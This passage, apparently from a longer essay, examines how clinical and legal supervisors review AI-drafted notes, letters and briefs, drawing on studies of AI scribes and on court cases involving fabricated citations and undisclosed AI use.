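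An omission is usually harder to question than an invention because it leaves a reader nothing to ask about, but there are exceptions to both. An invented normal finding, such as "no calf swelling", looks like hundreds of true ones, and few readers would query it. Some omissions can be detected because real notes repeat themselves. Fox and colleagues found about a third of the facts they mapped in more than one place. If the examination section leaves out a finding that the diagnosis relies on, an attentive reader may notice the mismatch.

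A hospital could have a second AI system check the first one's notes, but the second system may not notice missing facts. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact from a note and asked a language model to score the altered and complete versions against the transcript. The altered version got the lower score 50% to 63% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When they added or changed a fact instead, the altered version got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time.

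The model did somewhat better when asked to list the facts that the transcript established and then look for each of them in the note. In one version of this method, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. If 30 notes in 100 had an omission, the check would flag about 15 notes, 11 of them correctly. A flag would therefore be a good reason to look at a note, but about 19 of the 85 unflagged notes would also have an omission. Fox and colleagues also found that the settings that worked on their test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to adjust the check using its own notes.

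Human reviewers may not share the models' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Both rates could be low, however, and catching an omission requires some knowledge of what the document should contain. A junior doctor who was in the room has that knowledge, but a consultant who reads her note later may not.

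### What clinicians correct and what they leave

The accuracy of the final record then depends on the person who signs the draft. Guo and colleagues examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and found 713 edits that the clinicians had made to the drafts. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses (some edits involved more than one). Clinicians evidently correct the substance of drafts and spend less effort on style.

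Only 29 edits, or 4%, changed how certain the text sounded. The drafts may usually have expressed the right amount of doubt already, or clinicians may have let overconfident sentences stand because nothing in them was false. The edits don't show which explanation is right. Guo and colleagues chose notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample also can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

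Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen them make errors checked more. The survey gives only a rough idea of how thoroughly clinicians check, partly because people may overstate how much they do. Selective checking can be sensible if it focuses on details such as doses rather than pleasantries, but the survey can't show whether clinicians checked this way.

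AI-drafted replies to patients' messages raise the same problem. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians reviewed 100 such drafts and flagged errors in 57. Unlike a doctor clearing an inbox, they had been asked to look for errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects rarely used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

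An experiment on mammograms suggests that people can check software's output poorly once they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and co-authors showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category presented as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct but 45.5% when it was wrong, and the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

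Those were one-line suggestions about an image, so the figures don't apply to notes. Fluent prose could plausibly be even more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found didn't test this directly.

### Copied-forward notes

Long before AI, doctors could produce finished-looking notes without much thought. With electronic records, a doctor can copy yesterday's note into today's and change only what is new. This keeps the history together and saves time, but an outdated sentence can stay in the record for days. If a doctor writes in the first note that the patient has no leg swelling, the same statement may appear in the next four even though nobody has looked again, and a consultant who reads all five may take them for separate observations.

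An AI scribe drafts each note from that day's conversation, which could give a hurried doctor less reason to copy text from earlier notes. But in the AI drafts that Guo and colleagues studied, clinicians deleted symptoms that seemed to come from an earlier context and had no support in the consultation.

A chart summariser could make the problem of copied mistakes worse. The Dutch tool reads the patient's notes in order, and if four of them repeat a mistake from the first, the model receives five matching statements and may have no way to detect that they share one source. A reader who compares copied notes can spot the identical sentences and become suspicious, but the summary rewords them and removes that clue. However, software could also search for repeated sentences much faster than a person and warn the reader that a finding was copied from an earlier note.

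### Faster records for people who missed the round

Many records are finished too late to help anyone decide. In the week the Dutch hospital study covered, 1,065 patients left hospital, but only 300 had a finalised letter that the researchers could consider. The comparison therefore leaves out the patients for whom a quick draft might have been most useful.

Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten first-year doctors who had just used an AI scribe on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. The doctors said that they normally often finished the notes hours after the round, so nurses and physiotherapists had to rely on hearing the plan from them. One thought that with a scribe "everyone would know the plan from 8am". Another said that a colleague who had missed part of the round could look up what the team had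 said and decided. A doctor with a hearing impairment valued having the scribe listen as well.

They also noticed that a scribe would change the round itself because, as one put it, "not everything is said out loud". The team would have to announce a patient's early warning score or current antibiotics for the software to record them. Some of the doctors thought this would improve the round, and it might, since Tschan's groups did better when their members reasoned aloud to the whole room. But a team could get that benefit without any software, because it would come from the talking.

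Ten people at the start of their careers described these expectations after a simulation, and none of the seniors whose habits would have to change took part. One participant suggested that a single junior could check and print everyone's notes while the others got on with urgent jobs. That would save time, but the checker would be less likely to notice if the notes left out part of a conversation that somebody else had led.

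Summaries can also help the doctor who signs them. April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found the drafts most useful for long-stay patients she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which was largely unrelated to the admission but mattered to the family doctor. The physicians reported less burnout during the pilot. They thought each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the computer logs showed a saving of at most three.

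### Judging the author from the note

A consultant who reads a trainee's note also forms an opinion of the trainee, much as supervisors do from how trainees speak. If software wrote most of the note, a clear and well-organised assessment is poor evidence that the trainee understands the case. In the comparisons above, researchers scored documents for quality or counted their errors, but did not ask supervisors to judge a trainee from an AI-assisted note.

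The comparisons also provide little information about the reasoning behind a record. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients placed 54 errors under "clinical reasoning", but that heading appears to include advice that broke the clinic's procedures. An assessment could contain every relevant fact without explaining why its author thought pneumonia was more likely than a clot, and a count of omissions might not include the missing explanation. Researchers could ask consultants to read assessments written with and without AI help and predict how well each author would answer questions about the case, then ask the authors those questions.

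In the meantime, hospitals could show the consultant the junior's edits, using the kind of standard program that Guo and colleagues used to compare two texts word by word. If the draft didn't mention the calf and the junior added it, the consultant would see that she had noticed it herself. An unedited draft would be harder to interpret, because she might have checked every line and found it correct, or might not have read it.

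## Surveys and case reports of AI use unknown to supervisors

A list of a junior doctor's edits to a note helps the consultant only if he knows that software wrote the draft. Otherwise, he will assume she wrote the whole note and question her as he would have before software drafted notes.

The supervisor's usual questions are suited to catching common human mistakes. A junior doctor may overlook a finding or give it too little weight, so he asks what else she considered and why she rejected it. If the AI draft lists other diagnoses, she can answer from the list. He would learn more by asking whether she examined the legs before or after she read the draft, and whether "no leg swelling" came from her examination or from the patient. He has no reason to ask either question if he thinks she wrote the note herself.

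He is also more likely to mistake a clear note for evidence that the junior understands the case, and to count one opinion twice, as described earlier.

### What surveys of AI use measure

Many professionals use AI at work, but the best-known figures don't show how many of their supervisors know. *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025), an article for the American Medical Association, reports that 66% of physicians in the association's 2024 survey used some kind of AI in their practice, up from 38% a year earlier. Those figures cover physicians in general, not just trainees, and "some kind of AI" can include software that the hospital installed.

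Garvey also cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75% of the world's knowledge workers used AI at work, and 78% of those users, or about 58% of all knowledge workers, brought their own tools. Some of them may talk openly about using a private chatbot account, so the 58% is not a measure of secret use. A supervisor may also be unaware of AI use that the employer has approved. For example, a junior doctor may use the hospital's approved scribe every day and never mention it when she presents a case. She has broken no rule, but she has still left the consultant without that information.

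Kimberly Lomis, who works on medical education at the AMA, told Garvey that very few of the residents she talks to use AI to get a quick answer. Most say they use it for administrative tasks or to test their ideas. That may be true, but residents have a reason to emphasize acceptable uses when talking to a senior figure in medical education.

A better survey would ask about one recent case instead of general habits. Researchers could ask a trainee whether she used AI on the last patient she presented, what she used it for, and whether she told her supervisor. They could then separately ask the supervisor whether the trainee had used it. Comparing their answers would give a rate of AI use unknown to supervisors, though this rate would be too low if people who conceal AI use from their supervisors also conceal it from researchers.

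### Reasons to say nothing

Some people don't mention using AI because they consider it as trivial as using a spellchecker. Others expect to be worse off if they disclose it. The interviews described earlier found that trainees avoid asking for help when they fear for their reputation, and admitting that software suggested the diagnosis could feel like a similar risk.

The fear of being marked down for using AI has some basis. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, noted that research had found people averse to the outputs of algorithms, but not to the people who use them. Experiments since then have found that people rate others lower for using AI, including clinicians rating other clinicians. If supervisors do the same, trainees who are honest about using AI will look worse than equally reliant trainees who keep quiet.

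Supervisors can hardly promise to ignore what they learn about AI use, because they want to know about it partly to judge the work differently. But they can judge the work separately from the person. For example, a supervisor could check an AI-assisted plan more closely without concluding that the person who presented it is lazy.

### An outline that passed between two law firms

Legal cases provide the most detailed records of undisclosed AI use, because courts can demand sworn explanations. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute. The sanctions order and declarations (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) show how one document passed from lawyer to lawyer.

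The court had appointed a retired judge as special master to handle a dispute over which documents the insurer could withhold. He asked both sides for a further brief. The most senior lawyer on the plaintiff's team, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial, so he put together an outline using three AI tools: CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool and Google Gemini. He sent it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates.

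| April 2025 | What happened | What people knew or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | The senior lawyer emailed the outline | He didn't mention AI, and the K&L Gates lawyers didn't ask where the citations came from |
| 11th | The associate sent round a first draft | He had checked the cases he found himself, and assumed that the ones in the outline were already checked |
| 12th and 13th | Both partners commented, and Ellis George took over the final checks and filing | The K&L Gates partner presumed that someone would check the citations, but didn't confirm it |
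| 14th, about noon | The team filed the brief | The senior lawyer also assumed that someone had checked the citations |
| 14th, later | The special master queried two cases, and the team replaced them and filed again | The K&L Gates lawyers still didn't know about the AI |

About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The special master had found the brief persuasive enough to look up the authorities it cited. He wrote that he had come close to including the false material in a judicial order.

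The associate's declaration shows how the source of a text affects what people check. He verified every case he had found himself, because he knew where they came from, but none of the cases in the senior lawyer's outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and thought highly of that lawyer's standards. In the ward example, the junior uses the software without the consultant knowing. Here the senior lawyer used it, which probably made questions less likely, since few associates question whether a respected partner's cases are real.

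The second filing is the clearest example of people treating AI errors as ordinary slips. The K&L Gates partner thought that the errors were most likely limited to two cases, and that trouble with formatting and uploading the document had caused them. The corrected brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. When a language model has supplied the citations, two invented ones suggest that there are more, whereas two citation errors by a person are probably slips, and correcting them solves the problem.

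However, the senior lawyer knew about the AI and also replaced only the two cases the special master had queried. He had read the California State Bar's guidance on generative AI and knew he should check the AI's sources. Disclosure would have given his colleagues a reason to check them, but he didn't check them himself despite knowing about the AI.

K&L Gates also had a policy, which blocked access to tools such as CoCounsel for staff without special training. Neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. The policy applied only to what the firm's own lawyers could use, so it did not cover an AI-assisted outline emailed by another firm.

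These accounts come from lawyers who were facing sanctions and so had an interest in stressing what they hadn't known. The special master said he had no reason to doubt the accounts. He called the affair a "collective debacle", struck out the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests on the disputed documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He didn't penalise any lawyer individually, but wrote that sending the outline without disclosing its origins had put the other lawyers "in harm's way".

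### Draft rulings that judges had not reviewed

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Both later explained what had happened when questioned by Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT on a ruling in a case about the company CorMedix. According to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*, Neals wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against both the judge's policy and the law school's. The court published the ruling on 30 June. About three weeks later, according to Grassley's letter to the judge, the defendants' lawyers pointed out that the ruling attributed statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. Neals withdrew it the next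 day.

In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft a temporary restraining order, which the court published on 20 July. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Wingate (2025) described the tool as a "foundational drafting assistant" that the clerk used to bring together public information about the case.

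Both judges said that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, and that these two had gone onto the public record without that review. Neals said his was an early draft that should never have appeared. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight" but did not say whether he had known that the clerk used Perplexity.

By the judges' own account, they had no chance to catch the AI errors in their staff's drafts, so these cases don't prove that judges can't catch such errors. A reviewer might have caught the false quotations by opening the cited sources, as the defendants' lawyers evidently did. The lawyers could also ask their clients what they had said, which no reviewer in the judge's office could do.

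The judges chose different remedies. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must attach a printout of each cited case to the final version. Neals put his existing ban on generative AI into writing and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, also has a policy of several levels of review.

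Wingate's remedy seems better designed, because it works whether or not anyone admits to using AI. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and the judge can check quotations against the attached copies. But a draft could still describe the parties wrongly or omit an important precedent, even if all the attached cases were genuine.

Neals already had an unwritten ban on AI when the intern used ChatGPT. A ban may even make AI use harder for the judge to discover, because staff who have used it can't warn the judge without admitting misconduct. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors saw more to gain from embracing the technology. On the other hand, a ban is simple, and if staff obey it, the judge doesn't need special questions for AI drafts.

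The federal courts as a whole have taken a looser approach. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) circulated interim guidance on 31 July, after both rulings. It recommends that people independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. A law clerk could follow this guidance and still decide not to tell the judge about using AI.

### Five cases that did not exist

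The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the leading English judgment on lawyers who rely on other people's AI-assisted research, although nobody proved that anyone had used AI in the Ayinde case itself. A homeless man was suing his local council for temporary housing. A solicitor at Haringey Law Centre, a charity, was responsible for the case and supervised a paralegal. They instructed a pupil barrister (one still in training), who wrote the legal grounds and cited five cases that did not exist.

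The law centre didn't normally check citations from barristers, and it had not occurred to the solicitor or the paralegal that one would rely on invented cases. They trusted the barrister as a specialist. The council's solicitor found the problem and wrote to them on 4 February 2025.

Over the following month, staff at the law centre received several strong warning signs. They asked the barrister for copies of the five cases the same day, but she did not provide them. On 18 February, the council wrote again to say that the cases did not exist. The paralegal asked again, and the barrister promised to send them. On 4 March she instead supplied a draft reply to the council, told the paralegal that she was still learning, and asked whether someone could review it. The solicitor gave instructions to send the reply with "me" and "I" changed to "we". The reply described the false citations as "cosmetic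 errors".

The solicitor and the paralegal said the wording of the draft had led them to think the citations contained only minor mistakes. When they got to court on 3 April, they realised that the cases did not exist. Anyone at the law centre could have searched a public database for the five names in a few minutes. The supervisor didn't need to know about AI to ask the right question, because the opposing side had already asked it. He accepted a written account from the person whose work was in doubt instead of having the citations checked directly.

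A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to the High Court. The High Court found no fault with the paralegal, because she had passed everything on to the people responsible and done as they told her. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or rely on someone else who did, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court also required heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures so that everyone understands these obligations.

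A barrister denied using AI tools, but said in a second statement that she may have searched on Google or Safari and taken account of AI-generated summaries without realising what they were. If so, a disclosure rule would not have helped, because she didn't know she had anything to disclose. Unknowing use is likely to become more common as AI text appears in ordinary search engines and office software.

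The court couldn't find out where the citations came from, either. The barrister said she had taken them from her own digital list of cases, which she had deleted after a senior colleague advised her to use a recognised legal search engine instead. The advice was sensible, but deleting the list removed the only record of how the error arose.

She also said that nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, though her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. In a separate case, a barrister from other chambers took over a hearing from her and told the judge that her documents cited non-existent cases. The replacement had to present the argument in person, and so had good reason to look up the cases cited.

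### A chatbot's answer in a congressional filing

Supervisors who know that their staff use AI sometimes still don't notice it in a particular document. The Washington Post (2026) reported in August on a summary that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office had submitted with an amendment to the annual US defence bill. A member of her staff had pasted in a chatbot's answer along with its time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

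Luna was not surprised. She said that most congressional staff use such tools, and she knew that her own staffer preferred Claude to Grok. The public record includes the pasted text but doesn't show who read the summary before the office filed it, so the episode is weaker evidence about supervision than the court cases. It does show that knowing staff use AI doesn't ensure that anyone checks the output, because anyone who had read the first line would have seen the problem.

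### Why the cases give no failure rate

Court cases show how failures can happen, but not how often they do. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed in the same months without trouble, or how many errors colleagues caught before filing. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts said in October 2025 that it knew anecdotally of incidents involving AI but didn't systematically track them nationally.

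The incidents that come to light also involve errors that are unusually easy to expose. Anyone can search for an invented court case, and the opposing side in a lawsuit has a strong interest in doing so. If the AI had instead left out a real case that weakened the argument, the supervisor might never have known. Mistakes are even less likely to come to light in hospitals, because no opposing team checks the junior's note and because omissions were the most common error in the comparisons of AI-drafted records described earlier.

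### Questioning trainees about their use of AI

Supervisors can ask trainees about their AI use without waiting for them to volunteer it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposes a way for senior doctors to do this. Abdulnour and colleagues worry that trainees may lose skills, never acquire them, or learn the software's mistakes. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

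Their method, DEFT-AI, extends an older teaching framework whose initials stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching.

1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks how the trainee put the case together and arrived at her list of possible diagnoses. He also asks which AI tool she used, what she typed into it, how she tested its answer, and whether it influenced, replaced or added to her own thinking.
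2. **Evidence.** He asks what supports her diagnosis and what counts against it, then what she knows about the tool's purpose, its limitations and the evidence for using it. He may ask her to present a case without AI.
3. **Feedback.** She reflects on what she missed, both about the patient and in her use of the tool, and he responds to that.
4. **Teaching.** He covers the gaps in her medical knowledge and in her ability to judge and question AI output.

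The discussion ends with advice on how the doctor should use AI in future. For risky or uncertain tasks, Abdulnour and colleagues recommend working like a "centaur", dividing the work with the AI so that she keeps the important judgements for herself. For well-defined, low-risk tasks, she can work like a "cyborg", going back and forth with the AI throughout.

In an invented conversation about the breathless woman, the consultant asks how the junior arrived at pneumonia. The junior mentions the fever, the X-ray and the matching diagnosis in the draft. He asks whether she read the draft before or after seeing the patient, and she says before. He asks whether she checked with the software what else could cause these symptoms, and she says no. He asks what counts against pneumonia, and after a moment she mentions the left calf. He then asks what was in the draft about the legs and where it came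 from. She checks and finds that "no leg swelling" was the patient's own answer. Asked what she would do differently, she says she would examine the patient first. He explains how clots in the leg and lung present, and advises her to write down her own diagnosis before opening the draft, but to let the software format the medication list.

The consultant learned about the calf by asking about evidence against pneumonia, a question a good consultant might have asked without any new method. By asking about AI, he also learned that the junior's opinion and the opinion in the draft were not independent, and that the software recorded a patient's answer in words that could be mistaken for an examination finding. He can use both facts with his other patients that day.

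A full conversation like this could easily take ten minutes, about as long as the whole visit to the patient on the rounds in Qatar, so supervisors would have to save it for selected cases. On an ordinary round, the consultant could just ask whether the trainee formed her view before or after seeing the AI's answer. This would take a few seconds and give him much of the benefit. If he asks everyone, every time, trainees also need not feel that they are admitting to a fault when they answer.

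### What training programmes require

Consultants who start asking will mostly have to set their own rules. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits residency programmes in the United States, has no AI-specific policy or disclosure requirement. Bruce Levy, who directs a training programme at Geisinger College of Health Sciences, told Garvey that his organisation was still working out how trainees should use AI. He wondered, for example, whether they should have to show they can write a note before software writes notes for them.

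WMed's *Residents and Fellows*, guidance from a medical school in Michigan, requires disclosure when AI tools "contribute meaningfully" to clinical documentation, decision support or educational materials. It also says that when AI contributes to a clinical decision, trainees should use it under the guidance of supervising faculty.

This is a reasonable start, but the trainee has to decide what counts as meaningful. A junior who read the pneumonia draft and agreed with it may believe it contributed nothing, since she would have said pneumonia anyway. The guidance also doesn't specify whom the trainee should tell. It mentions entries in the medical record and telling patients, but a trainee could do both without telling the consultant on the round.

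None of these responses comes with evidence that it helps supervisors catch more errors. Abdulnour and colleagues offer a teaching framework, the judges described new office procedures, and the medical school published guidance. DEFT-AI would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could plant errors in AI drafts, have trainees present from them, and randomly assign consultants to question the trainees as usual, with the one extra question, or with the full method. They would need to record how long each consultant took, because those using the full method might catch more errors simply by having more time to think.

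### Whether supervisors have a stronger claim than patients

Hatherley argues that clinicians have no general moral duty to tell patients when they use machine learning to support a decision. His argument concerns systems that make predictions or recommendations and don't change after the hospital installs them. He leaves open whether telling patients might be wiser. He doesn't discuss supervisors, but someone could try to use his reasons to argue that trainees needn't report their use of AI.

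Hatherley responds to four arguments for disclosing AI use to patients. The first is that the systems carry risks. He replies that hospitals and regulators should deal with serious risks before anyone uses the system, instead of asking patients to accept them. The second is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which he thinks would imply an impossibly broad right to refuse anything in health care that worries them. The third is that the information could change a patient's decision. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who notes that doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these. The fourth is that patients can't share in a decision that nobody can explain to them. Hatherley answers that disclosure wouldn't help, because the doctor could still give no reason beyond the AI's output.

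Most of this reasoning applies much less well to supervisors. A consultant may well ask a junior whether her plan comes from a lecture, a guideline or a colleague, and he can judge the answer in a way that few patients could. "The AI said so" is a poor explanation for a patient, but it gives a consultant a reason to look more closely. He is also responsible for the decision, so his claim to the information doesn't depend on any right to refuse AI.

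Hatherley's reply about risk even supports telling supervisors. One safeguard he relies on is that doctors make many decisions in teams. When a clinician in a team uses a system, he argues, the system becomes part of the team's decision-making, and the team regulates its influence as it would a biased colleague's. But colleagues can hardly correct for software they don't know about. In *Lacey*, lawyers from two firms worked on the brief, and the associate checked his own cases but not the ones the AI supplied.

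One of Hatherley's warnings does apply here. He fears that disclosure could become a way to avoid accountability, because a clinician who has announced the use of AI may feel that she has done her duty. A junior could likewise say that the software suggested the antibiotic and consider the matter the consultant's problem. And once software drafts every note on the ward, the consultant learns nothing from being told that AI helped with one of them. He would need to know which parts came from the software, what the junior had concluded before she read its output, and what she has checked since.
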